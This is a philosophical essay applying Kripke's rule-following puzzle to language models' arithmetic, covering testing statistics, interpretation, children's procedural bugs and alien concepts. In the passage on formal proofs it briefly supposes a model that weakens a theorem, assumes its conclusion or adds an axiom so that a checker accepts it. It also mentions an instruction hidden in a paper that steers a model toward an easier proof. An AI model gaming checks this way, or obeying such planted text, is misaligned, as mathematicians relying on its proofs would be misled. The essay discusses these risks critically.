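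That second objection is weak for language models, because researchers do have to infer what a model is doing. But simplicity can mislead them, because the rule that is simplest to write down may not be the easiest for a network to learn. For example, the rule of checking only the next column for a carry takes longer to state than addition does, but it requires less computation, since the model never has to trace a carry along the whole number.

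In 1983 David Lewis based the appeal to simplicity on the claim that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Two things with the same electric charge are alike, while two things that are each "green before 2100 or blue afterward" may have nothing in common. Adding is less natural than having a charge, and quadding is even less natural because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Lewis held that if several functions fit the way a speaker uses a word, the speaker means the most natural of them. On this view, Jones means addition even though nothing in his head singles it out.

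Lewis's appeal to naturalness explains why quus strikes everyone as a silly interpretation, which most replies fail to do. But Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics also object that Lewis gives speakers almost no part in determining what they mean, which makes it hard to see why they are usually the authority on it. James Shaw has tried to keep the insight without the metaphysics. On his view, "plus" means addition because addition is the most regular way, in the everyday sense of "regular," to continue from the clearly good uses of the word.

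For a language model, naturalness would give us a reason to choose addition over a function that gives the same answers in the range people have tested. It helps much less once the answers differ. Addition doesn't fit all of Lucie-7B's totals, so before calling it the most natural function that fits, we would have to decide which totals to set aside as mistakes, and the dispute is mostly about that decision.

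One mathematical reply is that a learner may eventually arrive at the right rule even though no finite set of examples fixes it. The theory of learning in the limit studies learners whose guesses settle on the truth as evidence accumulates. For example, a learner reading an endless sequence of numbers can start by guessing that they are all positive and change her guess at the first one that isn't. She changes her mind at most once, and her final guess is correct whatever the sequence contains. Similarly, someone could assume that a model adds and give up the assumption at its first wrong total.

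Such a learner never knows whether she has reached her final guess, so even after a billion sums, no one can know by this method that the model adds. The method also counts a single slip as proof that the model was never adding. Barman and colleagues object more fundamentally that the method works only if "every" and "positive" keep the same meaning as the sequence gets longer, which is exactly what the skeptic questions. They also cite a result that learning of this kind fails if the evidence leaves any two outcomes beyond the training range about equally probable. A trained network still gives some continuations far higher probabilities than others outside that range, though the skeptic may think our evidence leaves them about equally probable.

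### Correction by other people

Kripke doesn't think the missing fact exists. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition. He suggests they may say so if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes are not bizarre. Answering 115 to 68 + 57 looks like a forgotten carry, but answering 5 would be bizarre. Talking this way is useful because it helps us know whom we can deal with, as when a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

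Wright (1984) points out that a community's usage can't establish an objective meaning any more than a lone speaker's can. Humanity has done only finitely many sums, and a function like quus can match all of them. Kripke can accept this because he has given up on objective facts about meaning. But then he has explained when people say that Jones means addition, not what would make it true. He also relies on people following a norm for when to say that someone means addition, and critics such as Boghossian argue that if there are no facts about following rules, there are none about following this norm either.

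Capable language models do fairly well by Kripke's test. They agree with us on easy sums, and we recognize many of their errors, such as a dropped carry. But Barman and colleagues think it matters that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, which records past judgments about a fixed set of cases. They add that a practice of correction determines which answers are right but doesn't explain what ability produces them.

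Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when people talk with a language model, only the people make judgments. They decide whether its output is correct and bear the responsibility for relying on it, while the model undertakes no commitments. On his account, to have a commitment is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and make you live with the consequences. No behavior could show that a model holds such a position, however capable the model became, but Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system.

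The contrast with a frozen benchmark is overstated, since users correct chatbots in conversation and developers use human judgments to train later versions. Fenoglio's criterion avoids this problem, but it makes correct answers irrelevant by definition. Although it may be a good account of responsibility, it can't help an engineer tell whether a model that has added six-digit numbers correctly will do the same with seven-digit ones.

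### A doubt that covers people too

Barman and colleagues treat a model's training text as the finite history of use in Kripke's puzzle. They conclude that success on new problems, even problems outside the training range, doesn't establish that a model has acquired a rule, because each new test only makes the finite history longer. They also conclude that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite use at all. In their view, the sudden collapse of accuracy on longer sums is what we should expect from the puzzle about plus and quus. They argue that a learner needs two abilities to get from examples to rules, and they propose tests for both. The first is abstraction, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and the second is recursion, which lets a fixed procedure run for as long as a problem requires.

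Their claim about new problems is right, but it also applies to their own tests. A model that writes the formula a − b might use the minus sign for a function that differs from subtraction on some untested numbers. A test of recursion stops after some number of steps, and the model's procedure could change at the next one.

The skeptic's doubt also applies to people. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* gives the example of a child who continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111 because she is listing the solutions of (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0. No finite list of correct answers from her or her teacher would exclude every rule of this sort. The doubt is just as strong for an accountant as for a language model, so it can't be a reason to credit only the accountant with addition. Anyone who wants to treat them differently has to give evidence of a difference between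 them.

The lesson about what to expect from models doesn't follow from the puzzle. Kripke's skeptic makes no prediction about thirty-one-digit sums. She can suppose that a model's function departs from addition at any point, even beyond every number that anyone will ever write down, and a model that computed such a function would have a perfect record. Her argument would be just as strong if Lucie-7B had added hundred-digit numbers flawlessly. The model's collapse is ordinary evidence that it doesn't reliably carry out addition on longer numbers, and it has no bearing on whether finite use can ever fix a meaning.

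In practice, people rely on tests without having answered the skeptic. Schools examine children and manufacturers test chips, and *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* says such tests give an "operational guarantee" of behavior that fits the rule. The strength of that guarantee depends on which errors the tests could have caught.

### What a thousand correct sums rule out

Correct answers can make it very unlikely that a model has only memorized the totals. The whole numbers below a million, counting zero, form 10¹² ordered pairs. Each total can be as large as 1,999,998, which takes 21 bits to store, so a complete table of sums would fill about 2.6 trillion bytes. The seven billion weights of a model like Lucie-7B take up about 14 billion bytes at two bytes each, less than a hundredth of that. Storing 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one entry would halve the table, but it would still be far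 too large. The training text would also have to contain nearly all of those sums, which would take trillions of tokens of addition.

A network could still store a smaller table and combine its entries by some further procedure. There are only a hundred pairs of single digits, and only a million pairs of the three-digit groups in which some models read numbers. So the calculation rules out a memorized list of whole sums, but not a method that uses memorized parts, such as the column method.

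A clean record also limits how high the model's error rate is likely to be. A model that errs on a proportion p of sums gets a thousand randomly chosen sums right with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent. So if a model answers a thousand such sums without an error, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent.

The limit holds only for sums drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the tester picks numbers at random below a million, 81 percent of the pairs consist of two six-digit numbers. A thousand draws have only about a one in a thousand chance of including any pair with both numbers below a thousand, so a model that gets only those sums wrong would almost certainly pass the test. The test also doesn't measure accuracy on seven-digit numbers or on sums written out in words.

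The number of correct answers matters less than which alternative rules they exclude. A thousand random sums would quickly expose a model that checks only the next column for a carry, since it gets the first digit wrong about one time in twenty. But suppose a model looks four columns ahead and guesses only if all four add up to nine. With numbers below a million, it would err on about one sum in ten thousand, so it would get a thousand random sums right roughly nine times in ten. Someone who suspected this could ask for sums like 444,445 + 555,555, where a carry has to travel from the last column to the first. A hundred of these would be much better evidence against this particular rule than the thousand random sums, because a model that guesses would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of getting them all right.

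No finite test can rule out every function that differs from addition somewhere, but some differences are more plausible than others, given what we know about how networks learn. A failure just past the longest sums in the training data is easier to explain than one at an arbitrary nine-digit number, because the lack of longer examples could have caused it. This doesn't answer the skeptic, since both functions are still possible, but it should inform the choice of what to test next.

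Even if we could exclude all the rival functions, we wouldn't know how the model gets its answers. Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, Blockhead, explains why. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts it, a large and clever team works for a very long time to prepare the best reply to anything a judge could ask, for a machine that only looks up the replies. The machine could talk as sensibly as a person, but the intelligence in its answers would be the team's. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

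Nobody could build such a machine, as the table of 10¹² sums shows on a small scale. But excluding a lookup table excludes only one way of producing the answers. A system could add by columns, count upward one at a time from the first number, combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit, or write a short program and run it. If two of these methods are exact, they give the same total for every pair of numbers, so even an infinite list of correct answers would not show which one a model uses. Researchers need other evidence, such as the pattern of the model's errors, the steps it writes or the activity inside the network.

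### Can a model's proof justify a theorem?

A small chance that a model departs from the rule without anyone noticing may be tolerable when adding up a shopping bill, but less so in mathematics, where people expect certainty. Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs written by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, even if the models become far more reliable than human mathematicians.

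Tanswell and Berg observe that a person can have excellent reasons to believe a theorem without having mathematical justification for it. These reasons can include an expert's word or the result of a Miller-Rabin test, which checks whether a very large number is prime. A composite number has a small chance of passing, and repeating the test can make this chance lower than the chance that a long conventional proof contains an error. Mathematicians still don't count a passed test as a proof. Kenny Easwaran suggests this is because a proof should convince an expert who considers each of its steps, whereas the test also requires trust in how someone chose the numbers for it. Tanswell and Berg conclude that reliability isn't what separates mathematical justification from other kinds.

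Tanswell and Berg then apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a pattern that matches ours in every case we have checked but differs in later ones. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5, though Tanswell and Berg don't claim that the model follows this rule, or any rule. They argue that finite training is consistent with any output in a new case, so a good record can show at most that the next proof is probably correct.

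An obvious objection is that the same is true of human mathematicians. The reply is that the argument isn't a skeptical one. Humans share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely extend concepts in different ways and easily correct the differences when they do. Language models share neither with humans, and they already respond in strange and unpredictable ways.

This answer concedes more than Tanswell and Berg acknowledge. Once they appeal to experience, their argument depends on how strangely models actually behave rather than on Kripke's puzzle. Their examples come largely from systems such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later models could behave less strangely. So it is hard to see how the argument could hold no matter how good models become. Tanswell and Berg can still say that a good record doesn't make a model similar to us, but then they need evidence that the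 remaining differences affect its mathematics.

A mathematician could check the proof, but Tanswell and Berg think this is harder than it sounds, because people are bad at watching for rare errors in work that is usually fine. Staying alert becomes harder as the models get better. Mathematicians who review each other's papers often look at the main ideas and trust the author with the routine passages. A model may make an error in a routine passage that no competent mathematician would make, and its fluent style makes the error hard to notice.

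Programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language without tiring. But somebody has to translate the ordinary proof into that language, and if a language model does it, Tanswell and Berg see the same problem again. If the checker rejects the proof, the translation may be wrong. If it accepts the proof, the model may have changed the theorem into something trivial, assumed what it was meant to prove, or added an axiom. Someone could also hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to produce a formal proof of an easier result. A person would have to examine the formal version to be sure, and formal proofs are very hard to read.

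The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, gives the best reply. If people have already stated the theorem in the formal language, the model's unreliability doesn't matter, because the checker's core program examines the finished proof. A person has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but not the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. Tanswell and Berg's worries about an accepted proof mostly concern cases where the model also wrote the statement. When people have fixed the statement, a proof that treated 2 + 2 as 5 on line 1,389 would fail at that line.

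Some risk remains. The definitions behind an advanced theorem can be long, and people may get them wrong. The checker or the hardware may contain an error, as the Pentium did. But these risks are just as great when a person writes the formal proof. They are also close to the ones mathematicians accepted with the Four Color Theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in 1977 by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Tanswell and Berg may be right that such proofs often don't help anyone understand why a theorem is true, but they admit that many conventional proofs don't either.

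Ringer's reply establishes what the theorem means, but not which concepts the model has. Lean defines "+" for whole numbers, in effect, by the two equations that determine addition. An accepted proof is therefore about addition even if the model that wrote it computes some other function when asked for a sum, or has no concept of addition at all.

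## When should a mistake be read as a correct use of a different concept?

Suppose a friend watching boats with you points to a ketch and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged its position. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely saw it correctly and uses "yawl" for the boats you call ketches, in which case what he said is true. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave this example in 1974 to show that we can't work out what people believe without also working out what their words mean.

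The same choice arises when a model writes 392 for 147 + 255. It may be wrong about the sum, or it may be right about a different operation that it writes as "+." Kripke's skeptic thinks no fact could settle which reading is correct. People still make such choices every day when they interpret each other, and philosophers have tried to say which principles should guide them.

### Solving for meaning and belief together

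Davidson called the general task radical interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes an interpreter who meets speakers of a language she doesn't know at all. One of them says "Gavagai!" when a rabbit runs past. Whether he says it depends on what the sentence means and what he believes, and at first she knows neither. To get started, she assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place. She can see the rabbit, so she supposes that he believes there is one and is reporting it. She also assumes that he reasons more or less logically. These two assumptions make up the principle of charity.

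Charity in this sense is a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness. Davidson held that nothing counts as having beliefs unless they are largely consistent and true, so an interpreter who can't find such a pattern has found nothing to interpret. Charity still allows her to find mistakes. Davidson sometimes wrote of maximizing agreement between speaker and interpreter, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this misleading. The interpreter should attribute a false belief to a speaker when everything else she knows about him makes that more reasonable than attributing a true one.

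Richard Grandy had proposed a different principle, humanity, in 1973. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires to the speaker that are related to each other as ours would be, even if some of the beliefs are false. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only man who has a martini is in the garden, and he is a philosopher. Paul has no idea that the man in the garden exists, so it makes more sense to say that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him than to make his remark true by taking it to be about the man in the garden.

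Suppose a model answers 392 when asked to add 147 and 255. An interpreter who only wanted to make the model right as often as possible would look for a function that gives 392 for those numbers. Grandy's interpreter would notice that anyone who adds column by column but forgets to carry the 1 from the units gets 392. This is an understandable error for someone who is adding, so there is no need to look for another function.

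Davidson's interpreter has only behavior as evidence. In a reply to him, David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his brain, and have to work out from this what he believes, wants and means. Lewis kept a version of charity close to Grandy's. We should attribute to Karl the beliefs that someone with his history and evidence ought to have, and these may be false.

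Daniel Dennett tied belief more closely to behavior. On his view, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well enough. To take that stance is to ask what the system should believe and want, given its situation, and to predict that it will act accordingly. A good player can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that on such views beliefs and desires are attributed together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. When a system makes an arithmetic error, the prediction fails. We could then attribute a different goal to it, but only if that goal predicted its answers better.

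In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn denies that interpretation requires charity. He argues that if we could only interpret people as mostly right, the worry that our beliefs about the world might be wholly mistaken would not arise, which he considers absurd. Davidson welcomed this result, so the argument will persuade only those who already take the worry seriously. McGinn proposes establishing what speakers perceive before deciding what they believe or mean. We can do something similar with a language model, because we can find out exactly which tokens it received. If the tokenizer has split two long numbers into chunks that make their columns hard to line up, a wrong total may be an ordinary mistake about badly presented numbers rather than a correct use of a different concept.

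### Reading beliefs off a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's project to computers. The interpreter starts from the computational facts about an AI system, rather than all the physical facts about Karl: its structure, weights, internal activity, inputs, outputs and history. From these, and perhaps some facts about the system's surroundings, she tries to work out its beliefs, its goals and the probabilities it assigns. Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his project for a real person, since nobody knows enough about anyone's brain, but researchers can have nearly all the facts about an artificial network.

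Chalmers stresses that knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might represent an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Similarly, finding 402 inside a model wouldn't tell us whether the model takes it to be the total or is only considering it.

The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a second system keeps a running list of the first system's attitudes. His example is a chess program whose log records the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the wrong sum might record the goal of giving the total of 147 and 255, the judgment that the units make 12, the false judgment that there is nothing to carry, and the answer 392. This log would support the shared-concept reading, because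 it contains the right goal and one false belief. A log with only expectations about which digits usually come next, and nothing about totals, would support the view that the model has no concept of addition.

But nobody can write such a log without first interpreting the network. To record "the units make 12," the logger must already have decided that some internal state stands for a sum, and not for another function that has the same value in this case. Chalmers turns to theories of what gives mental states their meaning. Some appeal to the information a state carries about the world, others to how the system uses the state. He thinks the information theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. Theories based on use work better for those, but they often leave several interpretations open. An interpreter who looks inside the network therefore has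 more evidence, but still needs charity to choose among the readings that fit it.

Such evidence can be mixed, as in one of Chalmers's examples, where a model had some of the dispositions that go with a belief but lacked others. Researchers altered GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that false belief would. But given the words "Rome has a tower called," it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower."

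Chalmers uses broad notions of belief and desire that don't require a mind, so that researchers can study AI systems without first settling whether they have minds. In this broad sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. But a log of such attitudes wouldn't by itself show that a model reasons with the concept of addition, since a pocket calculator might have a log of the same kind.

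He also suggests that a system that keeps giving the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, while one whose answer changes with the wording of the question has no stable belief on the matter. An interpreter could therefore begin by asking for 147 + 255, then 255 + 147, then how many sheep a farmer with 147 has after buying 255 more. If the answer is always 392, the interpreter has a consistent error to interpret. If the answers are 392, 402 and 412, no function of the two numbers fits them all, and the model is probably slipping or guessing.

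### A function for every record

Suppose an interpreter is determined to be charitable to Lucie-7B about its wrong totals beyond thirty digits. She can define a function L as follows:

L(x, y) = the total the model wrote, if someone has tested it on x and y

L(x, y) = x + y, otherwise

If an interpreter takes the model's "+" to mean L, a function that matches every total the model has written and gives the correct sum in all other cases, then the model has never made a mistake. But she could interpret a random number generator the same way. She could have defined L to fit whatever the model wrote, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote these totals and not others. It also gives her no reason to expect any answer to the next sum except the correct one, which she has good reason to doubt. If the model gives two answers to the same sum, she can keep L by making it depend on the time of day.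 Charity this unlimited is compatible with any set of answers, so it gives her no information about which concept the model uses.

One problem with L is that its definition is at least as long as the record of wrong totals it was supposed to explain. Recording a thirty-one-digit total takes about 103 bits, or yes-or-no choices, so recording a hundred wrong totals takes about 10,300, and the definition of L has to include all of them. A rule of two or three sentences that reproduced most of the hundred totals would be far shorter, and whoever found it would have discovered a pattern in the errors.

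Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, describe the same problem for abilities. A gang's safecracker fails to open a safe. If the gang learns that he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, it can choose its banks accordingly. If it can say only that he opens these particular locks and not those, the description can't be refuted, but it doesn't help the gang plan its next robbery.

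Even a simple rule is credible only if it predicts errors that nobody used in choosing it. Someone who tries thousands of short rules on a small set of errors will probably find one that fits by chance.

### Children who follow the wrong procedure

Research on children's arithmetic is a good model for deciding this. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued that many pupils who seem careless are faithfully following a procedure with a fault in it, which they called a bug. One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 52 − 38, a child with this bug takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5, and writes 26 instead of 14.

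Brown and Burton wrote a program, BUGGY, that could imitate pupils with many different bugs. In one use, trainee teachers set problems for an imaginary pupil and tried to guess the bug from the answers. They then had to show that their diagnosis predicted new errors, by answering new problems as that pupil would.

A small calculation shows how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose a wrong answer fits the smaller-from-larger rule with probability 0.9 if the child is following it, and with probability 0.1 if she is making random slips. Each fitting error then favors the rule by 9 to 1. If the errors are independent, five of them favor it by

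(0.9 / 0.1)⁵ = 9⁵ = 59,049 to 1.

This figure compares how well the two explanations predict the errors. To get the odds that the child is following the rule, a teacher also has to consider how likely the rule was before she saw the errors. If she thought random slips were a thousand times more likely, perhaps because she had about a thousand possible bugs to choose from, the odds after five errors would still be about 59 to 1 in favor of the rule. She also needs problems where the bug changes the answer. A problem like 58 − 32 wouldn't help, because the answer is 26 whether or not the child has the bug.

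In 1980 Brown and Kurt VanLehn proposed repair theory to explain where bugs come from. A child who has learned only part of the procedure improvises when she comes to a step she can't carry out. For 305 − 108, she needs to borrow in order to take 8 from 5, but the next digit is 0 and she has never learned to borrow from a zero. She may skip it and borrow from the 3, which gives her 107 instead of 197. Another day she may handle the zero differently. No single rule then fits all her answers, even though the gap in her procedure stays the same.

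### Another method or another concept?

Five fitting errors can establish that a child follows the smaller-from-larger rule, but not that she has a different concept of subtraction. She may mean subtraction and have a bad method for doing it. A charitable interpreter could instead say that "−" means column-by-column difference to her, and that 26 is the correct answer for 52 and 38. Column-by-column difference is a well-defined function, but it isn't subtraction, because adding 38 back to 26 gives 64, not 52, and swapping the two numbers doesn't change the result.

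To find out, a teacher could give the child 52 marbles, take 38 away and let her count the 14 that remain. If the child decides that her written answer must have been wrong, then 26 was a mistake by her own standard. She has our concept, or enough of it to recognize the error, and lacks only our method. If she sees no conflict because she treats written sums and marbles as unrelated, her answer is harder to interpret. She may have a different concept, or she may have none and just be filling in each column in a way that looks right.

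Her response to the teacher matters too. If she accepts that the class uses "−" for taking away and changes her method, she was using the sign with its public meaning all along, much as Burge's patient meant by "arthritis" what the doctor meant.

Sometimes the best explanation of an apparent mistake is that the person is using a different concept. Suppose someone writes 10 + 5 = 3 and 11 + 4 = 3. A short rule, "start again after 12", predicts both answers. When a colleague objects, she explains that she is working out times on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. She understands the objection and stands by her answer. The child with the marbles also followed a short rule that predicted her answers, but she gave up 26 when she saw what the answer was supposed to be.

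We can use simplicity and successful prediction to work out what procedure someone follows, and their response to correction and deference to public usage to help work out what the procedure is for. An interpreter needs both kinds of evidence to call a wrong answer a correct use of another concept. This also limits how far interpretation is indeterminate. Davidson thought that several theories could fit a speaker equally well, and that choosing between them was like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But "she means subtraction and has a false belief" and "she means something else and has a true belief" lead us to expect different responses when we check her answers with marbles, even if they may look equivalent when all we have is a page of answers.

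When testing a language model, the tester should also object to some correct totals, because the model may change any answer that a user disputes. The model is treating the sum as its standard only if it gives up the incorrect total, 392, and keeps the correct one, 402.

### What models' errors reveal about their procedures

Baeumel and colleagues came close to treating a model as Brown and Burton treated pupils. They specified a faulty procedure that checks only the next column for a carry, and compared the errors it predicts with those of real models. Their data could support the same kind of calculation. Under this rule, the model gets the first digit wrong only when the next column sums to nine. Suppose the alternative is a model that adds but slips equally often when that column sums to nine and when it sums to ten. Of the hundred possible digit pairs, ten sum to nine and nine sum to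 ten, so about 10 in 19 of its errors should fall on nines. If ten errors all fell on nines, they would favor the rule over the alternative by (19/10)¹⁰, or about 613 to 1.

Even strong evidence of this sort would point to a different method rather than a different concept. Because the rule involves guessing, 147 + 255 would sometimes come out as 402 and sometimes as 302. A function gives one value for each pair of numbers, so no function makes both answers correct. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same sum will get the same answer each time, but that answer will depend on incidental details of the network's weights. It is much simpler to say that the model has an unreliable way of finding the sum.

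The short rule "count, then take away a hundred" fits most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting errors, but not all, and nobody uses "how many" that way. The errors would suggest that the model uses a different concept only if the rule also predicted its errors on new rows of symbols and the model kept its answers when shown the correct count. Without that evidence, the errors are more likely to be slips in counting.

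If slips at a constant rate already account for a model's errors, as they do for several models that Bie and colleagues tested, a hidden rule has little left to explain. Such slips don't account for Lucie-7B's errors, but that is no reason to call its long totals correct by some other standard unless someone finds a rule that predicts them.

### An argument from the whole mind

Cappelen and Dever think the case for the shared-concept reading should start from much simpler observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers that it is Paris. They argue that anything that understands English questions knows what the words mean, and that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions and goals, and choosing answers to suit a goal takes reasoning.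 They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They don't claim that each step holds by definition, only that it is reasonable, as it is when we make the same inferences about people whose brains we have never examined.

Errors are the obvious problem for this argument. Cappelen and Dever reply that children say absurd things all the time, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. They grant that the kind of error matters. We still believe that someone can add if they forget to carry a 1 and say that 3,477 and 2,508 make 5,975, but we have reason to doubt it if they say that 1 and 1 make 3.

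Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's normal conditions may depend on its training, which would affect which errors count as easy ones for it. They compare a hollow mask of a face, which looks to people as if it bulges outward. We don't take this illusion to show that people can't see, because human vision developed among faces that do bulge outward. On that view, a thirty-one-digit number is outside Lucie-7B's normal conditions, as a hollow mask is outside ours.

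This defense is too easy if every problem outside the training range counts as abnormal, because then no failure there could count against the model. Cappelen and Dever give another example that is more convincing. ChatGPT was asked how a farmer could get a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that held everything. It gave the many-crossing solution to the usual puzzle, in which the boat holds only one of them at a time. When told to read carefully and not to assume it knew the puzzle, it had the farmer take everything across at once. Cappelen and Dever compare the model to a student who reads too fast. That explanation could have failed, since the warning might have made no difference.

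Cappelen and Dever also discuss Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to small movements of its trainer. Researchers often use the story to suggest that a model only imitates reasoning. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that Hans could add, but they imagine a mathematician who finds proofs by watching how his audience reacts to each chalk mark. If he can prove lemmas this way and use them to prove theorems, they say, he is doing mathematics by an unusual method. One could object that the audience is doing most of the mathematics. A language model is in a stronger position than Hans or the mathematician when it adds two twenty-digit numbers that nobody has added before, because nobody present knows the answer.

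The argument is weaker as a guide to disputed answers. When we describe "402" as an answer to our question, we already assume that the model uses "+" and the numerals as we do. That assumption is fair for ordinary sums, and we make it about strangers too. But beyond thirty digits, most of Lucie-7B's totals are wrong by our standard, and the output alone no longer favors either reading them as mistakes or reading them as correct uses of a different concept.

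Goldstein and Levinstein work in the opposite direction, starting from philosophers' theories of belief and desire and asking whether models meet their conditions. They find strong evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world, but only suggestive, inconclusive evidence that the models' behavior is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. This uncertainty matters for Cappelen and Dever, who say that their account fails if one part of it does. If models have no goals, the steps in their argument that lead to beliefs and reasoning are also in doubt.

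### Concepts that people don't have

The rival functions discussed so far are easy to understand. Column-by-column difference, for example, takes one sentence to explain, and any reader can learn to compute it. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider the stranger possibility that an AI system might have contents that no human language can express. They imagine that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a system medical records, weather data, court rulings and much else. It picks out a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. The factor may be a disease we know, or it may fit none of our categories.

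A system could use English words with different meanings, so its English output wouldn't settle whether it has made a mistake or correctly used a different concept. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a bank's AI system that gives a mortgage applicant the number 550. She asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank replies that designers trained the system on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and that with other training data the same program might have learned to guess people's favorite movies. If that history gives the number its meaning, then a low score for a reliable borrower is a wrong credit score rather than a correct measurement of some unnamed property. By the same reasoning, a model's wrong totals would be mistakes in addition, because the model learned "+" from people who were adding.

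A follower of Davidson would object to the idea of alien content. On this view, we interpret other speakers by finding our own beliefs and meanings in them, so if we find none, we have no reason to think that they mean anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognize an activity as intelligent sorting without having any category that sorts things the same way. This seems right, since the system in their example could keep predicting who will fall ill while nobody could say what it was detecting. They also reply that AI systems may have no desires, and only something analogous to beliefs, in which case Davidson's method wouldn't apply. They repeat this second reply in *Going Whole Hog*, where it fits badly, because much of that book argues that ChatGPT has both beliefs and desires.

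Cappelen and Dever don't think alien contents would end communication. People might find a content of their own that overlaps with the alien one or plays a similar role. They might also adopt the alien content by introducing a word for it, such as "gloobish." If "gloobish" just means "has whatever feature makes the red light flash," people learn very little by using it. For the word to stand for the feature itself, they would have to defer to the system as they defer to experts, and it is unclear whether anyone can defer to a machine that way.

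Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Xeno-Interpretability* to look for such contents inside language models. They use "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. They point out that most research starts from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and looks for something in the network that matches it, so it would tend to miss anything else.

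Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a mathematical argument. Any set of a network's internal states defines a property, that of belonging to the set. If there are infinitely many states, there are more such sets than finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. Real networks have finitely many states, but N states still form 2ᴺ sets, far too many to describe one by one. The argument proves little about minds, because it applies equally to the states of a thermometer. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of these sets are arbitrary and represent nothing. As with the function L, being able to define a set doesn't show that the model uses it.

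They therefore set three conditions for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same structure in different contexts, changing it must reproducibly change the model's behavior, and attempts to say what it represents must keep failing or producing conflicting answers. One of their imaginary examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising musical cadence, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these, but the feature might represent something more exact.

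The third condition is the weakest, because it depends on how hard people have looked for a familiar explanation. The small network that learned to add around a circle might have met all three conditions before researchers recognized its method as ordinary trigonometry. Cappelen and Dever mention a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL that another model tentatively labeled as responding to truth, skin or sun. The neuron may detect something we have no word for, or it may respond to several unrelated things.

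Pierucci and colleagues also recommend that researchers who find a candidate in one set of data test its effects on another, using a procedure fixed in advance. Anyone who wanted to excuse a model's wrong totals by appealing to an alien concept would likewise have to find the structure in the network, then use it to predict which sums the model will get "wrong" and what it will write instead.

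## Do accounts without concepts explain the behaviour better?

An interpreter who finds no rule, familiar or alien, behind Lucie-7B's wrong totals may conclude that the model has no concept of addition. Philosophers call an explanation deflationary if it attributes no concepts or reasoning to the model. The term covers several quite different arguments, and only some of them imply anything about what a model will write next.

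### "It only predicts the next token"

The most common argument is that developers trained the model to predict text, so when it writes 402 after "147 + 255 =", it is just producing the token that its training made most likely, and it need not know anything about addition. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) give the name "Justaism" to the habit of saying that a model is "just" something simple. They complain that people who argue this way don't specify which crucial capacity the model lacks.

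In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use the term "etiological strategy" for using facts about how a model came to be, or how it produces its output, to undermine the inference from its behavior to a mental capacity. People who use this strategy claim either that these causes fully explain the behavior, which makes the capacity superfluous, or that they rule the capacity out. Emily Bender and colleagues, for example, made the second kind of claim in 2021 when they argued that a model's text can't rest on any intention to communicate, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

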